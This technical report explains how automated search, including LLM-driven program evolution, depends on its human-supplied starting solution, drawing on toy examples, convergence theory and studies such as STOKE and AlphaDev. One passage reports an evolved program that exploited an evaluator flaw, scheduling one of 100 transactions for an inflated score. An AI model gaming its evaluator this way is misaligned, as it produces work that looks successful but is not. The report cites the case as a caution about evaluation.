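# How Automated Optimization Depends on the Starting Solution Humans Give It

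## What does it mean for a search to depend on its starting point?

Automated optimization uses a computer program to search for a solution that scores well on some measure. The solution may be a delivery route, a neural network design, a mathematical construction or a piece of software. The program produces a candidate, scores it, and generates the next candidate based on the score, sometimes for thousands of rounds. A search has a cold start if it begins from a random or empty solution, and a warm start if it begins from a known good one, such as a company's working code or a published method.

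The solution a search starts from is its seed. (Programmers also use "seed" for the number that fixes a program's randomness, which this report calls a "random seed".) The seed is often also the baseline, the existing method that a new result must beat, so knowing that a system beat its baseline isn't enough to know how far it moved from its seed. Some searches now use language models. In program evolution, of which Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best-known example, a model rewrites programs and the search keeps the higher-scoring versions. In autoresearch, an AI agent edits code, runs an experiment, keeps changes that improve a score, and repeats. Both usually start from something a person wrote.

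### A climb from two starts

A toy problem shows the mechanics. It has ten possible solutions, each with a score:

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 2 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 11 | 9 |

The ten positions are the search space, the set of all solutions the optimizer can produce. The evaluator is the program that scores each candidate; here it only reads the score from the lower row. The optimizer is hill climbing, a search that makes small changes and keeps those that raise the score. At each turn it checks the positions on either side of the current one, moves to the better of the two if it has a higher score than the current position, and otherwise stops.

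The climb starts at position 2, which has a score of 4. The neighbours score 2 and 5, so the climb moves to position 3. There the neighbours score 4 and 7, so it moves to position 4. The neighbours of position 4 score 5 and 6, both below 7, so the climb ends.

Another climb starts at position 7, which also scores 4. The neighbours score 3 and 8, so the climb moves to position 8. The neighbours there score 4 and 11, so it moves to position 9. The neighbours of position 9 score 8 and 9, both lower than 11, so the climb ends there with a score of 11.

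Position 4 is a local optimum because no single allowed change improves it, though a better solution exists elsewhere. Climbs from positions 1 to 6 end there, and climbs from positions 7 to 10 end at position 9. Each of these groups is a basin, the set of starting points from which hill climbing ends at the same local optimum (the best solution overall also counts as a local optimum here). *A Study of NK Landscapes' Basins and Local Optima Networks* (2008) likewise treats local search as mapping every solution to an optimum, and defines an optimum's basin as all the solutions that map to it.

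A seed's score is a poor predictor of where the search will end. Positions 2 and 7 have the same score, but searches from them end four points apart. Position 5 scores 6, which is better than position 7, yet a search from it ends on the lower peak. Basins also depend on which moves the optimizer can make. If it can jump up to five positions, a climber at position 4 can reach position 9 directly, so it is no longer trapped even though the scores are unchanged. A language model can in principle rewrite a whole program in one step, so it could reach almost any program from any seed. Experiments are needed to show whether models make such jumps in practice.

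### Five things that can fix a result

If a system returns a program that closely resembles its seed, or stalls below the score people hoped for, the seed may be responsible. The search space, the evaluator, the language model's training, or chance early in the run could also be responsible.

A search limited by its search space can look the same as one held back by its starting point. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) studied the uncertainty inequality, a mathematical problem where the aim is to make a certain bound as low as possible. AlphaEvolve had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and the three methods the researchers tested also stopped at 0.3521. They then replaced the original formulation, which people had also written, with one that was easier to optimize and covered a larger class of functions. With the same budget of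 $20 each, all three methods reached 0.3482.

A search can move far from its seed by exploiting a flaw in its evaluator. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) ran three program-evolution methods on a task of scheduling 100 transactions, with an evaluator that did not check for missing ones. The top program from one method scheduled only one transaction and scored about four times as high as any earlier result. Measured by distance from the seed, that program would count as highly original.

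The language model that proposes changes also biases the search. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models mutate small programs 300 times in a row and accepted every valid change, so that no evaluator steered the process. In 87% of the chains, the model produced fewer than 20 distinct program structures, while a traditional random mutation operator produced about 143 per chain from the same starting programs. The size of the initial program had a modest effect, while prompt wording and the choice of model had large ones. A model's training data may also contain the answer, which is why Gideoni and colleagues used models whose training data ended months before AlphaEvolve's results appeared. Prompts can supply knowledge too. When the same researchers ran one system on a circle-packing problem with a fixed initial program, it reached the best bound in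 all three runs with expert hints and in one of three without. Three runs per condition is thin evidence, but it is enough to justify caution when comparing systems with different prompts.

Chance is the influence most easily mistaken for an effect of the starting solution. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) started eight autoresearch runs from the same empty workspace, with the same model, on the same programming-contest problem. Their best scores ended between 68.3 and 100.0, and the gaps persisted after much more computation. If two of those runs had started from different human programs, an observer would readily have credited the programs with the difference. *AgentGA* (2026) proposes an explanation for agents that carry their working history forward, which is that the first file an agent reads or the first model it tries shapes every later turn.

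Laboratory biologists also have to separate the effect of the starting point from other causes. *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history* sorts the causes of an evolutionary outcome into adaptation, chance and history, and defines history as differences in genetic starting points. Isolating the effect of history requires deliberately varying the starting point and repeating the experiment many times from each one.

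To isolate the effect of an optimizer's starting solution, or seed, an experimenter has to change the seed and hold the search space, evaluator, model, prompt and budget constant, with enough runs per seed to average out luck. Comparisons between published systems rarely meet that standard. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2026) report in *HarnessTTT* that two rival systems beat theirs on one mathematical problem, but that both rivals had started from a much stronger, hand-designed program. They call the comparison "confounded by the initial program", so nobody can tell from those scores which system searches better.

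Giving two searches the same compute budget is harder than it looks. In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) replayed 600 logged runs and found that a single proposed program used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Methods with equal numbers of proposals could therefore differ in compute by a factor of 1.9. The seed can also cause a difference, because if the model rereads the parent program before each edit, a longer seed makes every edit use more tokens.

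### The retained seed gap

Given such an experiment, one number summarizes how much of a head start survives. Call the better seed A and the weaker one B. The retained seed gap is

R = (final A − final B) / (seed A − seed B).

Suppose two seeds score 0.60 and 0.40, a gap of 0.20. If their runs finish at 0.81 and 0.80, R is 0.01 / 0.20 = 0.05, and starting from the weaker seed made almost no difference to the final score. If they finish at 0.75 and 0.56, R is 0.19 / 0.20 = 0.95, because both runs improved by about the same amount and nearly all of the original gap remains. If they finish at 0.90 and 0.60, R is 0.30 / 0.20 = 1.5, because the better seed also improved more.

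Since each final score is the seed's score plus a gain, the formula can also take the form

R = 1 + (gain A − gain B) / (seed A − seed B).

This version shows two ways R can mislead. An optimizer that does nothing has R = 1 because both gains are zero. Every search has R = 1 at the start for the same reason, so a short budget will make almost any method look dependent on its starting point. An R of 1 after a long run also doesn't prove that the solutions stayed where they were, since two searches may both move far from their starting points and gain equally.

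R can be negative too. In the toy table, position 5 starts two points above position 7 and finishes four points below, so R is −4 / 2 = −2. Something close to this happens in real systems. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Evolving Inspectable O-RAN Slicing xApps with LLMs*, evolved programs that divide a mobile network's radio capacity among competing services. They kept the model, prompt, evaluator and budget of 64 proposals fixed, changed the seed, and made ten runs from each. Four of their seeds went as follows:

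| Seed | Seed score | Mean final score |
|---|---|---|
| Compact greedy rule | 0.204 | 0.564 |
| Program from prompting alone | 0.297 | 0.394 |
| Hand-written expert rule | 0.541 | 0.617 |
| Champion of an earlier evolution | 0.678 | 0.681 |

R is 0.91 for the expert rule against the prompted program, 0.16 for the expert rule against the greedy rule, and −1.8 for the prompted program against the greedy rule. The reversal in the last pair is unlikely to be luck, because on 200 fresh test cases the greedy seed's descendants averaged 0.608 and the prompted seed's averaged 0.436, with standard deviations of roughly 0.1 over the ten runs. R depends on the pair of seeds and the set-up, so it would be a mistake to quote one value as a property of the optimizer.

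We also can't tell from R which property of the seed mattered. Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari point out that the greedy rule and the prompted program differed in length (40 lines against 134), in structure, and in the knowledge they contained. One hint comes from a fifth seed, a crude rule that scored −0.048 but contained a formula for radio efficiency that the prompt left out. Its descendants averaged 0.529 on the fresh cases, higher than those of the prompted program, even though the prompted program had scored far higher as a seed.

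When two seeds have similar scores, small errors can change R a lot. Ma and colleagues ran their system for 15 rounds on the same mathematical problem, once from its default seed and once from the stronger program released with a rival system. The score rose from 0.896 to 0.922 with the default seed and from 0.909 to 0.930 with the stronger one. By their figures, the gap narrowed from 0.013 to 0.007, which makes R about 0.54, but the rounded final scores give 0.62. With only one run per seed, either value could easily be due to chance.

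Psychologists have long used a similar measure for anchoring, the tendency of people's numerical guesses to stay close to a number they have just seen. *Fooling with facts* (2019) reproduces the index that Jacowitz and Kahneman proposed in 1995. The index is the median guess after a high anchor minus the median guess after a low one, divided by the distance between the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman's average was 0.49, meaning that the median guesses differed by about half as much as the anchors did.

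### Same score, different solution

R compares only scores, so it can be small even when the final solutions are very different. The most common cause is a ceiling on the score. Suppose the seeds again score 0.60 and 0.40, and no solution can score above 1.00. If the runs end at 1.00 and 0.99, R is 0.05, even if each final program is clearly a polished version of its own seed. Real benchmarks have such ceilings. For the problem of packing 26 circles into a square, Ma and colleagues list half a dozen systems that all reached a score of 2.635983. R would be zero between any two of them, whatever their seeds had been.

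A virus experiment shows the same split without an obvious ceiling, as the effects of history almost vanished from the measured traits but mostly remained in the genes. Bedhomme, Lafforgue and Elena (2013), in *Genotypic but not phenotypic historical contingency revealed by viral experimental evolution*, grew 60 lineages of a plant virus that had adapted to different hosts on tobacco for 15 rounds. Afterwards, a lineage's earlier infectivity and virulence no longer predicted its later values, apart from infectivity on one host species. Yet 68 of the 94 mutations from the earlier phase remained, and the sequences had diverged further.

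Telling whether a search moved away from its seed therefore requires comparing the solutions themselves, and the answer depends on how similarity is defined. Gurkan and colleagues reduced each program to a skeleton, keeping its loops and branches and replacing the particular actions and conditions with placeholders. Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel (2026), in *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery*, used a separate model to turn each solution into an embedding, which is a list of numbers, and measured the angle between embeddings. This method takes little computation and works on any text, but it may rate two programs as nearly identical when they differ in one decisive line. Cai and colleagues tried to compare the programs' underlying ideas. They rewrote each program as a description of what it does, asked a language model which of two descriptions was closer in approach to a third,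 and fitted a map to thousands of these judgments. The map agreed with 85% of the judgments held back for testing, compared with 50% for guessing. On the contest problem, the eight runs ended in five separate regions of the map.

### Staying near, and paying for it

Discussions of these systems often combine the claim that optimizers stay near their seeds with the claim that staying near them leads to worse results. Comparing seeds with final solutions can support the first claim. Supporting the second requires showing that the same optimizer, on the same budget, could have found a better solution by starting or searching elsewhere.

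A search can stay near its starting point without ending up with a worse solution. Ochoa, Verel and colleagues (2014), in *Local Optima Networks*, note that in many combinatorial problems the good local optima cluster together in a "big valley". It therefore makes sense for a search that starts from a good solution there to stay nearby. The paper also describes an exception in the travelling salesman problem, where the task is to find the shortest tour of a set of cities. Close to the best tour, the valley breaks up into several separate funnels, so a search can have a score very near the best while in a funnel that does not contain the best tour.

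A small change to a program can also produce a large improvement. In one of the evolved network controllers, Dehghan Tarzjani and Krishnamachari found a coefficient of 11.8 that should have been about 2.19. When they corrected that one number by hand, the score rose from 0.32 to 0.73, although the program had barely changed by any measure of code similarity.

The toy table contains both cases. A climb from position 8 ends one step away at position 9, the best solution. A climb from position 3 also ends one step away, at position 4, which scores four points lower than position 9. Because both climbs cover the same distance, only a climb from the other side of the valley shows which one missed a better solution.

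## When does the starting point stop mattering in theory?

Some optimizers reach the best solution from any starting solution if given unlimited time. Rudolph (1994), in *Convergence Analysis of Canonical Genetic Algorithms*, proved this for a class of genetic algorithms. These keep a population of candidates, here strings of zeros and ones, and produce new candidates by mutation, which flips random bits, and crossover, which mixes parts of several existing candidates. The proof requires that mutation can turn any solution into any other, which holds if every bit flips independently with a probability strictly between 0 and 1. It also requires the algorithm to keep a copy of the best solution it has found.

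Under the first condition alone, the long-run odds of seeing any given population don't depend on the initial one, but the algorithm will find the best solution and lose it again infinitely often. Saving a copy of the best solution found so far prevents this loss. The 1994 theorems assume that the saved copy isn't used to produce new candidates. *Convergence of Evolutionary Algorithms in General Search Spaces* (Rudolph, 1996) gives conditions for the more usual arrangement, in which the best solution stays in the population.

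The argument is easiest to follow for the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm, which holds one solution of n bits. At each step it flips each bit independently with probability 1/n and keeps the result if it scores at least as high as the current solution. Even in the worst case, where all n bits are wrong, a single step produces the best solution with probability n^−n. The chance of not having found it after t steps is therefore at most (1 − n^−n)^t, which approaches zero as t grows.

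For 100 bits, n^−n is 10^−200, so this argument only guarantees an average wait of at most 10^200 steps. Trying all 2^100 strings would take about 10^30 steps. Rudolph concludes that the convergence property is "not of practical interest", because anyone can enumerate a finite search space in finite time.

### The price of one jump

Real waits are usually far shorter than that bound, and theorists use the Jump function to study what determines them. A string's score is its number of ones, except that strings with more than n − k ones, but not all ones, score very low. A hill climber gains ones until it has n − k of them and then stops, because flipping any single bit lowers the score. Only the string of all ones scores higher, and to reach it the (1+1) algorithm has to flip the k remaining zeros in one step without flipping any other bits.

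*Lower Bounds from Fitness Levels Made Easy* (2021) gives the probability of that step as (1/n)^k (1 − 1/n)^(n−k). The expected wait is one divided by this probability. For n = 100 it comes to:

| Bits that must flip together (k) | Expected trials | Time at one trial per minute |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 26,800 | 19 days |
| 3 | 2.65 million | 5 years |
| 4 | 262 million | 500 years |
| 5 | 26 billion | 49,000 years |

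Each additional bit multiplies the wait by 99.

The seed hardly matters on this function. With k = 5, searches from a seed with 40 ones and a seed with 90 both climb to 95 and get stuck there, so the retained seed gap is zero. Even a seed with 97 ones, which is nearer to the best solution than any local optimum is, doesn't help. It lies in the gap, where the score rises as ones disappear, so the search will almost certainly go back to 95.

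Distance to the best solution is also the wrong thing to measure when the slope continues beyond the gap. *An Extended Jump Functions Benchmark for the Analysis of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2021) studies a version of the jump function in which the gap lies further down the slope. The time spent stuck at the local optimum then depends mainly on how many bits must flip to reach any better solution.

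A higher mutation rate shortens the wait but doesn't remove the problem. If each of the 100 bits flips with probability 5/100 instead of 1/100, the expected wait at k = 5 falls from 26 billion trials to about 420 million. Choosing that rate requires knowing k in advance. *Fast Genetic Algorithms* (2017) proposes instead drawing the number of flipped bits from a distribution in which large numbers are uncommon but not negligible. This comes fairly close to the performance of the best fixed rate for every gap size. However, *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) notes that for a fixed k the wait still grows as n^k.

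Crossover can do much better. If two parents each have k zeros in different places, a child can inherit a 1 at every position from one parent or the other. *On the design and analysis of evolutionary algorithms* (Wegener, 2001) describes a genetic algorithm with rare crossover that solves Jump in time of order n² log n for any fixed k, and the proof holds for every initial population.

All these figures assume blind, independent flips. A language model can change five related lines of a program in one proposal, and those changes aren't independent, so the formula can't predict how long a program search will take. That time still depends on how likely one proposal is to contain everything that has to change together.

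### Restarting or continuing

A search stuck at a local optimum can wait for a lucky jump or start again elsewhere. Wegener's survey gives an example with two hills, one leading to all ones and a slightly lower one leading to all zeros. A search that climbs the lower hill has to flip every bit at once to reach the optimum, and these runs raise the expected running time to order n^n. A random start has nearly an even chance of climbing the higher hill within order n log n steps, so on average about two short attempts are enough. *On the Expected Runtime and the Success Probability of Evolutionary Algorithms* (Wegener, 2000) makes the point more generally: repeated short runs can be efficient even if the expected time of a single run is exponential.

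The comparison reduces to three numbers. Let p be the chance that a fresh start lands in the right basin, C the number of trials a climb takes, and q the chance per trial of jumping directly from the current local optimum to a better region. Restarting takes 1/p attempts on average, which cost C/p trials. Continuing takes 1/q trials. Restarting is cheaper when

C/p < 1/q, or equivalently p > qC.

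If a climb takes 1,000 trials and escaping a local optimum requires flipping three particular bits out of 100, then qC is about 0.00038, so restarting is better if more than one in 2,650 fresh starts lands in the right basin. If five bits must flip, the threshold drops to one in 26 million.

The difference is just as large on a fixed budget. If p is 5%, a budget of 100,000 trials allows 100 climbs, and the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The probability of making the three-bit jump within the same budget is 3.7%.

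Jump itself is the counterexample, because almost every restart climbs to the same barrier. With n = 100 and k = 5, a random string has a chance of about 3 in 10^24 of having more than 95 ones, and most of those strings lie in the gap anyway. Waiting 26 billion trials to cross the gap is therefore better than restarting, though both are bad options.

In practice nobody knows p, or how long a climb should run before it counts as a failure. For algorithms that always succeed eventually but take a random time, one restart schedule works without either number. *A Generic Bet-and-run Strategy* (2016) reproduces it as a sequence of run lengths beginning 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, in which longer runs are rarer. Schönenberger and Beyer (2025) report in *Optimal Restart Strategies for Parameter-dependent Optimization Algorithms* that it is worse than the best possible schedule by only a logarithmic factor.

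The calculation also assumes that each restart begins from a fresh starting point. If every restart returns to a single supplied program, p is the chance that a run from that program reaches the right basin, which may be close to zero. A large population doesn't automatically solve this. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) analyses how long a population takes to find both summits of a function with two equal hills. Without a safeguard, and unless the population is very large, copies of the first summit found usually take over, and the expected wait for the other is again at least of order n^n. If each new candidate competes only with its own parent, the population becomes a set of independent climbs, and ten of them find both summits with probability of at least 99.8%. That figure assumes ten random starts, whereas ten copies of one seed already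 well up one hill would nearly all climb that hill.

### When a good seed helps

Without its gap, Jump becomes OneMax, which scores a solution by its number of ones. OneMax has no local optimum apart from the best solution, so a (1+1) search always reaches that solution, and the seed affects only how long it takes. Antipov, Buzdalov and Doerr (2020) point out in *First Steps Towards a Runtime Analysis When Starting With a Good Solution* that even a seed with only √n wrong bits cuts the expected time by only about half when n is large.

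The last few corrections take most of the time. When i of the n bits are still wrong, each trial has roughly an i/(en) chance of improving the score, where e is about 2.718, so the wait for the next improvement is about en/i trials. For 10,000 bits, these waits add up to roughly 247,000 trials from a random start with half the bits wrong, and 141,000 from a seed with 99% of them right.

Under a fixed budget, how important the seed appears depends on the measure. After 100,000 trials, by the same estimate, the random start still has about 126 wrong bits and the good seed about 2. The retained seed gap is 124/4,900, or 0.025, so by that measure the result appears almost independent of the seed. However, the solution from the random start has about sixty times as many errors, so the choice of seed still matters a lot if the user cares about those last errors.

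How much a good seed helps also depends on the optimizer. Antipov and colleagues also studied a genetic algorithm that makes several heavily mutated copies of its solution, picks the best, and crosses it with the original, which removes most of the harmful changes and may keep a useful one. On a problem with n bits, a self-adjusting version takes time of order √(nD) from a seed with D wrong bits, compared with order n from a random start. For 10,000 bits and D = 100, starting from the seed is about ten times faster, if the constant factors are similar. Their lower bound on the time any algorithm would need is smaller still, so there may be better ways to use a good seed than anyone has found.

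Their paper warns that if the good solutions come from a simple hill climber, they may be local optima that are very hard to leave, and a random start might do better. This applies to most human baselines, because tuning a method by hand for years is much like hill climbing.

Whether that is a problem depends on where the other good solutions are. In *A New Adaptive Multi-Start Technique for Combinatorial Global Optimizations*, Boese, Kahng and Muddu (1994) produced 2,500 local optima for a travelling salesman problem with 100 random cities. They found each one by starting from a random tour and repeatedly replacing two links between cities, as long as the tour got shorter. Two random tours differ in about 98 of their 100 links, but all of the local optima differed from the best one in at most 48. Fewer than one in 10^60 of all tours are that close to it. Shorter tours also tended to be closer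 to the best, which is the "big valley" pattern that Ochoa and colleagues describe. Graph bisection, the problem of splitting a network in half while cutting as few links as possible, showed the same tendency, but its local optima were spread much more widely.

The researchers then applied this pattern to choose better starts. They used half of the budget for random starts and built the remaining starts mostly from links in the ten best tours so far. Across 50 problems, 200 climbs of this kind produced results that they estimated would take more than 5,700 climbs from random starts.

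A smaller measurement in the same paper bears directly on whether searches stay near their seeds. For one 100-city problem, Boese and colleagues compared 50 starting tours of each kind with the tours that the climbs produced. Converted from distances to shared links, the averages are:

| Starting tour | Links shared with its own final tour | Links shared with unrelated local optima |
|---|---|---|
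| Random | 2 | 2 |
| Built by always visiting the nearest city next | 73 | 61 |
| Built from the best earlier tours | 90 | 69 |

The same optimizer left a good seed almost unchanged but kept nothing of a random one, so a final solution that closely resembles its seed may simply mean that the seed was already good.

Aleti, Wallace and Wagner (2019), in *Is perturbation an effective restart strategy?*, tested whether randomly altering a local optimum and climbing again, as basin hopping does, helps a search escape. In experiments on 14,000 landscapes (a landscape is a problem together with its scores and allowed moves), it was ineffective wherever neighbouring solutions tend to have similar scores. They argue that most practical problems are like this, including the travelling salesman problem, and recommend completely random restarts by default. Their conclusion seems to conflict with the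 success of starts built from good tours.

The two results can both hold. Neighbours can have similar scores whether or not the good local optima are close together, and Boese and colleagues combined the parts that ten optima shared rather than altering one at random. Random restarts also have a known weakness on large problems, where almost all the local optima they reach are of average quality. Aleti and colleagues' default is reasonable when nothing is known about the problem, but I expect it to waste effort on any problem with a big valley.

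### Misleading scores and neutral changes

A problem is deceptive if improving the score leads the search away from the best solution. Wegener's survey gives an extreme case, TRAP, in which each additional 1 in a bit string lowers the score by one point, except that the string of all 1s has the highest score. The search moves from almost any starting point toward the string of all 0s, which is the furthest point from the best solution.

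On such a problem with 100 bits, a seed with 99 ones is one flip from the best solution but has the lowest score in the search space. Its first change leads to the best solution only about once in 170 times, and almost all the other changes lead away from it. Anyone choosing between seeds by score would also discard this one first. Deception is the usual motivation for novelty search, which rewards candidates for being different instead of for scoring well.

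A search can overcome small amounts of deception. *The Univariate Marginal Distribution Algorithm Copes Well With Deception and Epistasis* (2020) analyses a function made of pairs of bits that the search must set to 11 in order. The pair 00 scores better than 01 or 10, so the search often has to flip two bits together, which takes on the order of n² trials. There are n/2 pairs, so the (1+1) algorithm needs time of order n³, which is slow but far from exponential.

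A change that leaves the score unchanged can still bring a better solution within reach. Wegener's survey describes a function on strings of n bits where the score leads the search from most strings towards all zeros. From there, turning zeros into ones from left to right leads to the best solution, but every string on this path has the same score until the last. An algorithm that accepts ties moves back and forth along the path and reaches the end in time of order n³, while one that accepts only strict improvements stays where it joined the path and needs exponential time. An autoresearch loop that keeps an edit only when the score rises would likewise discard a reorganization of the code that left the score unchanged but made the next improvement easy.

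Accepting ties is sometimes the wrong choice. Wegener gives another function where flat side paths end in traps with the second-best score. The algorithm that accepts ties almost always ends up in a trap, while the strict algorithm usually stays at the junction until it finds the better route.

### Predicting how much the seed will matter

The starting solution should matter little if small changes keep improving the score from almost anywhere, or if fresh starts often land in a good basin and the budget allows many of them. It should matter a lot when every run begins from the same solution and the search space has many separate basins of unequal quality, which the search can leave only by making several changes at once.

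The starting point can matter even when the score has only one peak. Wegener describes functions with no local optimum except the best solution, on which the score rises along a path so long that the (1+1) algorithm needs exponential time, even with restarts. Two runs started far apart on that path would advance at a similar pace and keep most of their original gap for any practical running time.

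Aleti and colleagues review several methods for measuring such properties in advance. One takes a random walk through the search space and records how quickly the scores change, but it fails to detect neutral changes. Another checks whether better solutions lie closer to the best one, as they did for Boese and colleagues' tours. Researchers dispute how well this predicts success, and it requires an estimate of where the best solution is. A third runs full climbs from random starts and tests whether the first improvement in a new climb predicts its final score. If it does, the basins have regular shapes, and taking a few quick steps from each candidate seed may be a better way to choose between them than comparing the seeds' own scores.

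## Does rewriting an existing program find a different algorithm?

Two programs that give the same answers can differ in implementation or algorithm. Removing an unnecessary memory access changes only the implementation, whereas replacing four multiplications with one changes the algorithm. A change of algorithm often takes several edits that help only once all of them are in place, which stops a hill climber. The alternative to editing the existing program is to synthesize a new one from scratch and use the original only to check its answers. Researchers have compared the two approaches most directly on short pieces of machine code.

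### Random edits to machine code

*Stochastic Superoptimization* (Schkufza, Sharma and Aiken, 2012) describes STOKE, a tool that looks for the fastest sequence of machine instructions that does the same job as a given program, which a compiler has produced with its optimizations switched off. STOKE keeps one candidate of up to 50 instructions and repeats three steps.

1. It makes a random edit. About half the time it changes an operand, meaning a register or constant that an instruction works on. Otherwise it changes an instruction's operation to a similar one, swaps two instructions, or replaces a whole instruction with a random one or a blank.
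2. It computes the cost of the edited program.
3. It keeps or rejects the edit, depending on how the cost changed.

The cost has two parts, which *Learning to superoptimize programs* (2016) gives as a weighted sum:

cost = w₁ × errors + w₂ × running time.

To count errors, STOKE runs the candidate on 32 test inputs and counts the output bits that differ from the original program's, adding penalties for crashes and similar faults. It estimates the running time by adding up the typical delay of each instruction. A candidate with no errors on the tests goes to a theorem prover, which checks whether the two programs agree on every possible input. If they don't, the prover's counterexample becomes a new test. The prover is too slow to check every candidate, because it can do fewer than 100 checks per second, compared with nearly 500,000 test runs per second.

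STOKE always accepts an edit that lowers the cost. It accepts one that raises the cost with probability

exp(−β × (new cost − old cost)),

where β is 0.1. An edit that adds 10 to the cost therefore has a 37% chance of surviving, and one that adds 50 has a chance of about 1 in 150. This lets the search cross shallow dips that would stop a strict hill climber. Random edits can also turn any program into any other, which meets Rudolph's condition for the starting point to stop mattering in the long run.

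### Why STOKE also starts from random code

An early version of STOKE always started from the compiler's unoptimized code. Schkufza and colleagues report that this version consistently produced code as good as that of gcc, a standard compiler, at full optimization, but rarely as good as an expert's handwritten code.

Their explanation is that a compiler's optimizations are mostly small and independent, such as deleting a useless instruction or replacing a multiplication with an addition. Unoptimized and optimized code therefore use much the same algorithm, and a search can get from one to the other through changes that each improve the code immediately. The expert's code used a different algorithm. To reach it, a local search would have to build the new algorithm next to the old one, while its score kept getting worse, and delete the old code only at the end. They call the likelihood of this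 "so low as to be useless in practice".

They therefore split the search into two phases. The synthesis phase starts from random instructions and ignores speed, so that it can find correct programs far from the original. The optimization phase starts from the original and any programs synthesis found, and it scores programs on both errors and running time. Each phase had 30 minutes on a cluster of 40 dual-core machines.

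Schkufza and colleagues' main example is a routine from OpenSSL, a widely used cryptography library. It multiplies two 64-bit numbers, adds two more numbers, and returns a 128-bit result. gcc's optimized code does four multiplications and combines the results. STOKE found a version that does the whole multiplication with a single hardware instruction. It was 16 lines shorter than gcc's code, 1.6 times as fast, and slightly faster than the expert's version. They add that no sequence of short local improvements leads from gcc's code to STOKE's.

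A smaller case shows how a human program can lead a compiler away from a simpler solution. *Hacker's Delight*, a book of programming tricks, has a function that steps through three values in a cycle. The book's version avoids slow branches by using bit operations, which gcc translated literally. STOKE reduced 41 lines of unoptimized code to five by using instructions that copy a value only if a condition holds, which is the obvious way to write the function on a processor that has them.

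This is good evidence that changing the starting point can lead to a different algorithm, but it doesn't cleanly measure the seed's effect. Schkufza and colleagues changed the cost function along with the starting point, and they describe the early version's failures without giving numbers. The human program also still influenced the search from a random start, because it supplied the correct answer to every test.

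Synthesis also depends heavily on partial credit. STOKE's first scoring rule counted a correct value in the wrong register as an error in every differing bit. With that rule, the search did only slightly better than random guessing in the time that a more lenient rule needed to find a correct OpenSSL routine. Even with the lenient rule, synthesis failed on three of the 25 *Hacker's Delight* programs. One of them rounds a number up to the next power of two, so the correct answer contains a single 1 bit. A program that always returns zero is therefore wrong by only one bit per test, but it gives the search nothing to build on. On all three, optimization from the original program still produced code about as good as the compilers', which the researchers believe to be optimal. A cold start is thus a poor replacement for a warm one on problems with misleading partial scores, and running both takes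 only twice as much computation.

### When a near-optimal seed is enough

Google DeepMind's AlphaDev project included a more direct comparison of warm and cold starts. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) looked for short machine-code routines that sort a few numbers. AlphaDev begins each attempt with an empty program and adds one instruction at a time. A neural network, trained on earlier attempts, predicts which additions will lead to a correct and fast program, and a tree search uses these predictions to choose the next instruction.

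The researchers also adapted STOKE's method to sorting and gave it at least as much computing power and time as AlphaDev had. One version started from an empty program, and the other started from a correct, nearly optimal one, such as the best known human design.

| Task | AlphaDev | Random edits, cold start | Random edits, warm start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sort exactly 3, 4 or 5 numbers | 17, 28 and 42 instructions, against 18, 28 and 46 for the human programs | Missed the best program each time | Matched AlphaDev each time, with less computation |
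| Sort up to 3, 4 or 5 numbers | 4 to 6% faster than the human programs | Found no correct program | Slower than AlphaDev each time |

For the fixed lengths, the human seed was close to the best solution found. The human program for three numbers has 18 instructions and AlphaDev's has 17, and an exhaustive check of about 10^32 programs proved that no shorter one exists. AlphaDev saves an instruction when computing the smallest of three values A, B and C. An earlier step in the standard design has already ensured that B is no larger than C, so comparing A with B is enough. AlphaDev started from nothing and still arrived at a program only one instruction shorter than the human one, so a cold start doesn't guarantee an unfamiliar result.

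AlphaDev found a different structure for the variable-length routines, which need branches. The human program for up to four numbers checks how many there are and calls a separate sorting routine for each case. AlphaDev's program sorts the first three numbers and, if there is a fourth, inserts it with a simplified routine. The warm-started search never matched AlphaDev's speed on these tasks. Mankowitz and colleagues argue that it was biased towards programs near its seed and got stuck there. They support this with a two-dimensional map of the programs each search visited, in which those from both versions of the random search cluster densely around their starting point.

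Part of that gap may come from the evaluator. Measuring real speed after each edit would have been too slow, so the random search minimized the number of instructions, and the researchers timed its correct programs afterwards. AlphaDev optimized for speed directly. For routines that sort up to four or five numbers, program length turned out to be unrelated to speed, so even a search that escaped its starting program would have been optimizing the wrong measure. Maps of this kind also distort distances, so the dense patches are suggestive at best.

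Random starts improved STOKE's results but made those of its sorting version much worse. The results are compatible because the starting programs and the difficulty of synthesis differed. STOKE's warm start was unoptimized compiler output, the best result needed a different algorithm, and the synthesis phase could build that short replacement piece by piece. The fixed-length sorting seeds already used nearly the right algorithm, and a search from a random start had to find 17 or more instructions that work together. A human seed is most useful when it already has the right algorithm and synthesis is hard.

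### Seeding a whole population

Genetic programming evolves a population of programs by mutation and crossover, so a person can seed it with one program or many. In *Seeding GP Populations*, Langdon and Nordin (2000) tried an extreme case, using seeds that already matched all the training data. A hill climber using only the training score would have stopped immediately. Their selection scheme also rewarded smaller programs, which gave the search a reason to move away from the seeds, and the populations evolved towards programs that generalized to new data. They demonstrated this on image compression, two medical classification problems and consumer behaviour prediction.

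How the algorithm selects parents can also erase the effect of the initial population. Ahmad and Helmuth (2018) compared three ways of constructing the initial population with ordinary random initialization on five program-synthesis problems. They found no significant differences in success or diversity. They attribute this to lexicase selection, which chooses each parent by filtering the population through the test cases in random order. It seemed to produce similar populations quickly from all four starts. Five problems are too few to rule out small effects, and none of the four conditions started from a finished human program, so the study provides little evidence about warm starts from working code.

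### Small rewrites that add up to a new algorithm

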